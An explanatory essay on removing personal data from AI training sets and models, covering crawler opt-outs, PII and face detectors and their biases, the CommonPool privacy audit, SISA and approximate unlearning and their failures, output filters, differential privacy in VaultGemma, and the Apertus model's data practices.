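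The best evidence for language models comes from Fan and colleagues. Leaving out the sites that blocked AI crawlers removed 8% of the text, yet a model trained on the rest averaged 42.8% on ten tests of general knowledge, compared with 42.5% for one trained on everything. Leaving out over a thousand news sites, another 4% of the text, also made no real difference. But the models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and training on the filtered text gave worse results on medical knowledge because major medical publishers were among the sites that opted out. The average did not show this loss, just as it did not show the loss for one group in the age experiment.

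Defenders of requests can add that automatic removal skews data as well. When Fan and colleagues applied the crawler blocks by rule, the share of news and of science and technology in the training set fell, and the share of personal blogs rose. When the developers of the open language model Apertus applied such blocks to text they already had, English lost more text than the other languages (*Apertus*, 2025). Where a website provider sets the opt-out, the skew depends on who its customers are. Besides Shoptet, Lawenda identified two such providers, the shop platform IdoSell and the German hosting company PixelX.

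The reply is convincing on accuracy for a large general chatbot at current request rates. It is much weaker for a hospital's own model trained on a few thousand patients, where ten requests from people with the same rare condition could remove most of what the model has learned about it. The reply also doesn't address the complaint that some people wanted to ask and couldn't, since their data stays in the training set however accurate the model is.

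Automatic removal can skew the data more than removal on request, because it removes more, but a developer can predict the skew. It knows the rule before training starts, so it can count what the rule would delete from each subject or language and collect more text where too little remains. With removal on request, it learns whose data it must delete only when the requests arrive.

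## How well personal data can be found in training sets and removed from models

A developer can count what an automatic rule would delete only if its software recognises the data the rule covers. Finding the data is easier with removal on request, because the person can point to it. Removing what a trained model has learned from the data is equally hard either way.

### How detectors work

The simplest detectors look for patterns. An email address has an @ between two strings of characters, and a German bank account number (IBAN) consists of the letters DE and 20 digits. Software can also check an IBAN by converting it into a plain number under a fixed rule and dividing by 97. The remainder must be 1, which rules out about 99% of random strings in the same format. Pattern searches are fast and work in any language, but they miss names, which don't follow a pattern.

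A detector can look names up in a list, but this won't distinguish a woman called Rose from the flower. Named entity recognition does better. People mark the names in many sentences, and a model learns from them which words tend to surround a name. This takes far more computing power. *CIDR* (2026), which describes a large collection of industrial source code, reports that the developers scanned old versions of files with patterns and dictionaries instead of their learned name detector, because running the detector on each one would have taken too much computing power.

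A face detector draws boxes around possible faces and gives each box a confidence score. Software then blurs every box that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold blurs more faces, but also more cartoon characters.

Detectors are usually measured by recall, the share of real cases they find, and precision, the share of the items they flag that are real cases.

### An audit of 12.8 million images

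In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a public list of 12.8 billion images and captions compiled from web snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022. They downloaded a random 0.1% of it and searched the captions and the text inside the images with Presidio, Microsoft's free personal data detector, which combines pattern matching with named entity recognition.

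Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and government identity numbers in 4,100. Many of these were false alarms, since it mistook random strings of digits for identity or account numbers, and some of the names belonged to clothing brands or cartoon characters. The auditors therefore checked samples by hand, which was reliable but limited how much they could cover.

Their search for résumés shows how much work this takes. A keyword search returned 3,770 candidates, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. The auditors matched 168 of these to a real person, usually through a LinkedIn profile. They estimate that the whole collection contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés, and they regard this as a lower bound. Some of the résumés disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children. The auditors also found credit cards, passports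 and a photograph of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with a caption that gave the child's full name and condition.

The people who compiled CommonPool tried to protect privacy by blurring faces. In their own test, the face detector had a recall of 90.5% and a precision of 75.9%. Hong and colleagues ran a second, commercial detector on 100,000 random images and examined the 1,445 in which only that detector found a face. Of these, 854 showed a real person, which scales up to at least 100 million images with unblurred faces in the full collection. Most of the missed faces were tiny, but some were clear, and 48 of the 854 images showed children. Anyone who downloads the collection can also switch the blurring off.

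Some personal data is stored in the image file but isn't visible in the picture. About 102,000 of the audited images had a location tag, and in a sample of 5,000 of these, 28.6% gave precise coordinates. At that rate, roughly 29,000 photographs in the audited thousandth of the collection record exactly where they were taken. A detector that examines only pictures and captions would miss this.

### Whose data detectors miss

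Detectors miss names from some groups more often than others. In *Behind the Mask* (2022), Courtney Mansfield and colleagues inserted names into customer service messages and tested three systems that mask names. The error rates of all three differed significantly between groups, and the highest were for names associated with Black people and with Asian people and Pacific Islanders. The systems are a few years old, so the size of the gap has probably changed.

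The faces that the CommonPool detector missed were in darker images on average, and a second program estimated that they belonged to younger people. Hong and colleagues warn that these measurements are noisy, but they fit earlier research in which detectors did worse on darker skin.

Detection also depends on language, because a name detector needs text in which people have marked the names, and hardly any exists for most languages. The CommonPool audit concentrated on English, so it can't show how many Polish or Hungarian names a detector would miss. Apertus, a language model developed openly by Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, was trained on text in 1,811 languages, but its developers trained filters for toxic text in only nine of them.

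An automatic rule can therefore also leave some people out. People don't have to know about the rule or fill in a form, but the software has to recognise their kind of name, face or language. Those it misses may well be different people from those who struggle with forms.

### An example with a million pages

Suppose a training set has a million pages, and a detector finds 90% of the pages that contain personal data and wrongly flags 2% of the pages that contain none. The 90% is about the recall of the CommonPool face detector, but the 2% and the shares in the first column are invented.

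| Pages with personal data | Found | Missed | Harmless pages removed | Harmless pages as a share of all removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (5,000) | 4,500 | 500 | 19,900 | 82% |
| 5% (50,000) | 45,000 | 5,000 | 19,000 | 30% |
| 20% (200,000) | 180,000 | 20,000 | 16,000 | 8% |

The same detector can work well or badly depending on how common the data is. If a rule covers something rare, such as health posts by identifiable people, most of what the detector deletes will be harmless. A sensitive detector might find 99% of the pages with personal data but wrongly flag 15% of the rest. If 5% of a million pages contained personal data, it would miss only 500 of them but remove 142,500 harmless pages. A developer can reduce this loss by replacing the flagged words and keeping the rest of the page, so that a false alarm removes only a few words.

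Even a detector with high recall can miss many pages with personal data in a large training set. The first version of Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the average page has 1,000 tokens and 5% of pages contain personal data, a detector with 90% recall would miss 75 million of those pages.

The 90% also covers only what the detector was built to recognise. Clean Slate software misses cases even in official files. A pattern search finds nothing in Jana's post, and a name detector might flag only the clinic. A large language model could probably work out that the writer is identifiable. At an assumed price of 5 cents per million tokens, reading 15 trillion tokens with such a model would cost $750,000, a large sum for a university but not for Meta. The model would also make mistakes, and the company would still have to decide how identifiable a writer can be before a post should be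 removed.

### Deleting before the next training run

Once a developer has found a post, the easiest option is to delete it from the stored data and leave the current model unchanged. *SURGE* (2026), a collection of social media data for research, works this way. The maintainers apply confirmed removal requests in the next release and publish the number of requests so far in a changelog. They distribute post identifiers instead of the text, so researchers have to fetch each post from the platform and cannot fetch posts that their authors have deleted.

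CommonPool is also a list of links, and deleting images at the source had some effect. All the images were available when the compilers built the list in 2023, but by April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the audited sample no longer worked. About a fifth of these failed because the website refused access. But the captions stayed in the list, so a child's name can remain after the photograph is gone. People who downloaded the images earlier still have them.

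The report on the Italian language model *EngGPT2* (2026) contains a similar promise about training. Anyone who thinks the developers used their copyrighted data can send an email, and the developers will exclude the data from "future model iterations". The introduction mentions the rights of data subjects, but the offer covers only copyright, so Jana would have to hope that the developers apply it to personal data too.

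If a company is going to train a new model anyway, leaving out a post takes no extra work beyond finding it. This only works if the new model is trained from scratch, which companies don't always do. Apertus 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developers took the finished version 1.0 models and trained them further, the smaller one on about 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on about 2 trillion. If the developers had deleted a post from the training data between the two versions, version 1.5 would still have started from weights trained on it. Further training may weaken the model's memory of the post, but it isn't guaranteed to.

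Developers have a strong incentive to build on an old model, because it can take much less electricity than training from scratch. Xu and colleagues estimate that the main training runs for version 1.5 used about 1.1 gigawatt-hours, versus about 5 for version 1.0. A company that promises to leave someone's data out of its "next model" should therefore also say whether it will train that model from scratch.

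The same estimate gives a rough price for immediate retraining. At its assumed 560 watts per processor, 5 gigawatt-hours correspond to about 9 million processor-hours, which would cost about €18 million at an assumed €2 an hour. This is far too much for one request, but if the developer waited until it had 100,000 requests, the cost would be about €180 per request. The largest commercial models would cost much more to retrain.

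### Splitting the training data

Exact unlearning aims for the same result as full retraining with less work. The best-known method is sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated (SISA) training. As He and colleagues describe the basic idea, the developer divides the training set into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines the models' answers. When Jana asks for removal, the developer retrains only the model that learned from the part with her post.

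With 20 parts, one request costs a twentieth of full retraining. The saving shrinks quickly when requests arrive together, because they usually fall into different parts. If N is the number of parts and k the number of requests, each about one randomly placed post, the developer has to retrain on average

N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵏ)

models. The bracket is the chance that at least one request falls into a given part.

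| Requests handled together | Models to retrain, out of 20 | Share of full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

SISA is therefore useful for a few urgent requests but almost no help with a yearly batch of thousands. It could suit automatic removal better, because the developer knows the rule in advance. If posts expire after ten years, the developer can put posts of the same age into one part and retrain or drop only that part's model when they expire.

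An auditor can check SISA using records that show which part each post went into. But other parts may contain quotations of Jana's post, which would stay in, as they would after full retraining. The method also suits chatbots poorly, because each of the 20 models learns from only a twentieth of the text and the company has to run all of them to answer a question.

### Adjusting an existing model

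Approximate unlearning changes the finished model directly. Researchers relax the ideal of perfect retraining by allowing a small difference. An unlearning method U is certified if, for every set T of possible models,

Pr[ U(A(D), S) ∈ T ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ A(D ∖ S) ∈ T ] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. As before, A(D) is the model trained on everything and A(D ∖ S) is a model trained without the data to remove. The number e is about 2.718. If ε and δ are both zero, the updated model is exactly as good as a retrained one, and larger values allow more of a difference.

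He and colleagues show how this works for simple models, with an update that needs a single step:

w′ = w + m/(n − m) × H⁻¹g

- w stands for the model's current settings and w′ for the new ones.
- n is the number of training records, and m is the number to remove.
- g is the gradient of the error on the removed records. It points in the direction in which that error grows fastest.
- H describes how sharply the error on the remaining records curves, and H⁻¹ turns the gradient into the right distance to move.

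In a fully trained model, the changes that individual records would make to the model's settings cancel out. When some records are removed, a formula estimates the settings at which the changes from the remaining records would cancel out again. The developer then adds random noise to hide the error in this estimate.

The guarantee requires an error function with a single lowest point, which language models don't have. Their size is also a problem, because H would have 64 billion billion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters. Developers therefore use rougher methods, such as gradient ascent, which trains the model in reverse so that it gets worse at predicting Jana's post. They usually also train it normally on other text to preserve its abilities. This takes very little computation compared with retraining, but it has no proven guarantee.

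He and colleagues also propose removing records to different degrees. Their method fully unlearns records that make the model worse but only partly unlearns those that improve it, and it produced a more accurate model than full retraining did. The result still meets the certified definition, which allows some difference from a retrained model. But someone whose post was useful to the company would have their data removed less completely than someone whose post was not, which is hard to justify to the person who asked for the removal.

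### Checking whether a model has forgotten

The best way to check whether a model has unlearned personal data is to train a second model without the data and compare the two. Researchers can do this with small models and invented data, but a company that could afford to retrain for every request wouldn't need unlearning. Other tests need less computing. One is to prompt the model with the beginning of the removed text and see whether it produces the rest. Another is to check whether the model predicts the text better than similar text it has never seen. The removal has also failed if the model gives the text an unusually low probability, because this shows that somebody tried to remove it.

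*MUSE* (2025), by Weijia Shi and colleagues, applied tests of this kind to eight unlearning methods on language models with 7 billion parameters. Most of the methods made the models less able to repeat the text, but all except one still left clear signs of what had been in the training set. The methods often damaged the models' general abilities and couldn't handle large removals. They also couldn't handle successive requests, which is a serious limitation for removal on request.

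Some methods seem to hide information instead of removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models after quantization, a routine compression that stores each parameter with fewer digits. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve a model's abilities, models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% afterwards. Unlearning had probably changed the parameters so little that rounding erased many of the changes. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the forgotten facts, and the models recovered 88% of their former accuracy on other forgotten facts.

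These results matter most for models that people can download, since anyone can compress or retrain them. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can prevent this, and an imperfect method may still make its chatbot less likely to repeat Jana's post. These methods are improving, but a company that uses one should publish how it tested the result, including after compression and further training.

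### Filtering the answers

An output filter checks each answer for listed names before the user sees it. Adding a name takes almost no effort, and one filter can handle thousands of removal requests. Outsiders can test the filter by asking the chatbot, but they cannot test a private training set this way.

Filters that block a person's name also affect other people who share it. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. ChatGPT also refused to write the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over false statements about him, so it could not name anyone else called Brian Hood either. A more precise filter could block only certain statements about one person, but it would have to recognise them in every wording and language.

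To block something, the company also has to store a record of it. A filter for Jana would contain her name and probably something about panic attacks, so the list of people who asked for privacy is itself a sensitive file.

| Method | Cost of one request | Cost of 100,000 requests together | How to check it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete before the next model trained from scratch | A search | A larger search | Search the stored data again | Everything in the current model |
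| Retrain now, at the size of Apertus 1.0 | About €18 million | About €180 each | Training records | Copies in other people's posts |
| SISA with 20 parts | 5% of full retraining | Almost full retraining | Records of which part held the post | Copies in the other parts |
| Approximate unlearning | Low | Low, but the damage to the model adds up | Prompts, compression, further training | Often a good deal of the information |
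| Output filter | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Ask the chatbot | Everything, behind the filter |

### Protection that nobody has to ask for

A developer can also train a model so that it memorizes less of everyone's data. The easiest measure is to remove duplicates. Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel (2022) found that language models produced a text that appeared ten times in the training set about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Removing duplicates helps people whose data others have copied. In the CommonPool audit, 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site. Software finds identical copies easily, but it is harder to catch a copy that someone has quoted and commented on.

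Training can also discourage word-for-word repetition. A language model is normally trained to predict every token in a text. Apertus used a variant called the Goldfish loss, which does not train the model to predict about 2% of the tokens. The method chooses these gaps from the words just before them, so identical copies of a passage have gaps in the same places. If the model starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess the token at each gap, and its output soon departs from the original.

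*Apertus* tested this by planting passages from old books in the training set between one and 128 times. Even after 128 repetitions, the model couldn't reliably recite them. The method works less well on copies with small differences, because a changed word can move the gap and let the model learn the missing token from another copy. It also doesn't stop a model from learning facts. A model could fail to memorize the wording of Jana's post and still learn that a nurse at her clinic has panic attacks.

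Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee. A training procedure A is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set T of possible models,

Pr[ A(D) ∈ T ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ A(D′) ∈ T ] + δ

To train a differentially private model, a developer limits how far any one example can move the model in each training step and then adds random noise to the step. The formula that defines differential privacy is nearly the same as the one for certified unlearning. A developer asked to remove one record can therefore leave a differentially private model unchanged and still meet the certified definition, because the model is already close to one trained without that record.

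Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, in September 2025. It trained the model from scratch with differential privacy, with ε at most 2 and δ at most about one in 10 billion. Apart from the tiny δ, this means that studying the model can multiply someone's odds of correctly guessing whether a post was in the training set by at most e², or about 7.4. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that Jana's post was in the training set could become at most about 7% sure. Someone who starts at 50% could get to 88%.

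Google prompted VaultGemma with the beginnings of training texts and found no sign that it could continue them from memory. But the noise added during training made the model worse. In Google's own comparison, it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person. If two other members quoted Jana's post and all three texts ended up in different sequences, ε for her would be up to 6 instead of 2. Since e⁶ is about 400, that would guarantee almost nothing. Retraining also weakens the protection, because an observer can compare each new version with the earlier ones. According to Cohen and colleagues, a developer could protect all the versions together, but this can make the results much less accurate.

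Of these measures, only differential privacy comes with a proof. All of them help people who have never heard of AI training, and none require the developer to recognise which texts are personal. They therefore complement detectors well, but they don't satisfy someone who wants her post removed from the training set.

### Apertus as a working system

Apertus is worth examining because its developers have published its training data, code and methods, and combine opt-out signals, filters and removal requests.

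The opt-outs come from website owners. For version 1.0, the developers took the million domains that contributed the most English text and the million that contributed the most in other languages, and looked up their robots.txt files as of January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers, they removed its pages from all the data back to 2013. Pages stayed in if the site had no robots.txt file or wasn't on the list. An old health forum with few visitors could easily have been too small to check.

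According to the technical report for *Apertus*, the developers searched the training data only for email addresses, IP addresses and IBANs, and replaced them with markers. They skipped maths and code, where false alarms are common. Names, phone numbers, home addresses and illnesses stayed in unless another filter happened to remove the page, so Jana's post would have passed through unchanged. The developers call this a best effort at the scale of hundreds of terabytes, which is fair, but the official announcement that they removed personal data before training would give most readers the wrong idea.

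Version 1.5 added images and audio, where opt-outs work less well. Many image collections record only the address of the hosting service, not the page on which the picture appeared, so the developers couldn't tell whether the owner had objected. They noted this for the collections concerned and didn't treat the host as the owner. This gap is significant because 134 of the 168 résumés in the CommonPool audit came from three such hosting domains. For images and audio, the developers also relied mainly on filtering by each collection's publishers.

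For one collection that did record the pages, Xu and colleagues found that excluding the sites known to have opted out would remove about 2% of the images, while keeping only the sites with a robots.txt file on record would remove about 96%. Almost all of the difference comes from sites the developers knew nothing about, which they kept.

Anyone who wants personal data removed can also contact the dataset's owner or email Swiss AI, according to *Apertus 70B 2509*, Swiss AI's information page for the larger model of version 1.0. The use policy, as quoted in a forum thread about *Apertus*, says the developers will regularly publish a file of hash values, the kind of scrambled codes that California's deletion platform uses, to reflect the requests they have received. People who run the model can use the file to filter its answers, and the policy strongly advises them to apply a new one every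 six months.

The idea is sensible for a model that anyone can download. But according to the information page, no filter is available yet, so the part of the system meant to serve individual requests was missing, at least for that model. Even with a filter, somebody who asked in January might wait until July, and people who run the model are only advised to use it. The hash values have the same weaknesses as California's: a filter for "Jana Schmidt" might let "J. Schmidt" through, and anyone could hash a list of common names to see who had made a request.

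Xu and colleagues say they don't claim that their practices are legally sufficient. Few developers publish enough for anyone to find such flaws, so the ones in Apertus don't show that it protects people worse than other models. Its opt-out rule is stricter than one that applies only from the day a site objects.

### What a company can truthfully promise

Suppose a company receives Jana's request, finds her post in its training set and has no reliable way to take it out of the model. It shouldn't write that it has deleted her data, which would be false. It could truthfully write something like this:

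- We have deleted the copies of your post that we found in our stored training data. We may have missed quotations.
- We will not use those copies to train new models. Our next model will start from scratch (or will build on the current one, which learned from your post).
- We have set our chatbot to block answers that repeat your post or link you to it. The filter can fail if the wording is different.
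- The current model may still contain what it learned from your post. We keep a short record of your request so that the filter works.

This letter is less comforting than "your data has been removed", but Jana could act on it by asking the forum to delete the original, testing the chatbot herself or complaining to the regulator. The regulator could then apply the EDPB's anonymity test, where a filter mainly helps with the part about queries.

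A company that lets people download its model can promise less, because its own filter doesn't reach their copies. It can publish a filter and tell the people who downloaded the model about it. Apertus 1.5's developers can do this because they ask everyone to accept the use policy before downloading and can send them updates. They can't make anyone install the filter, or reach people who got the model from someone else.
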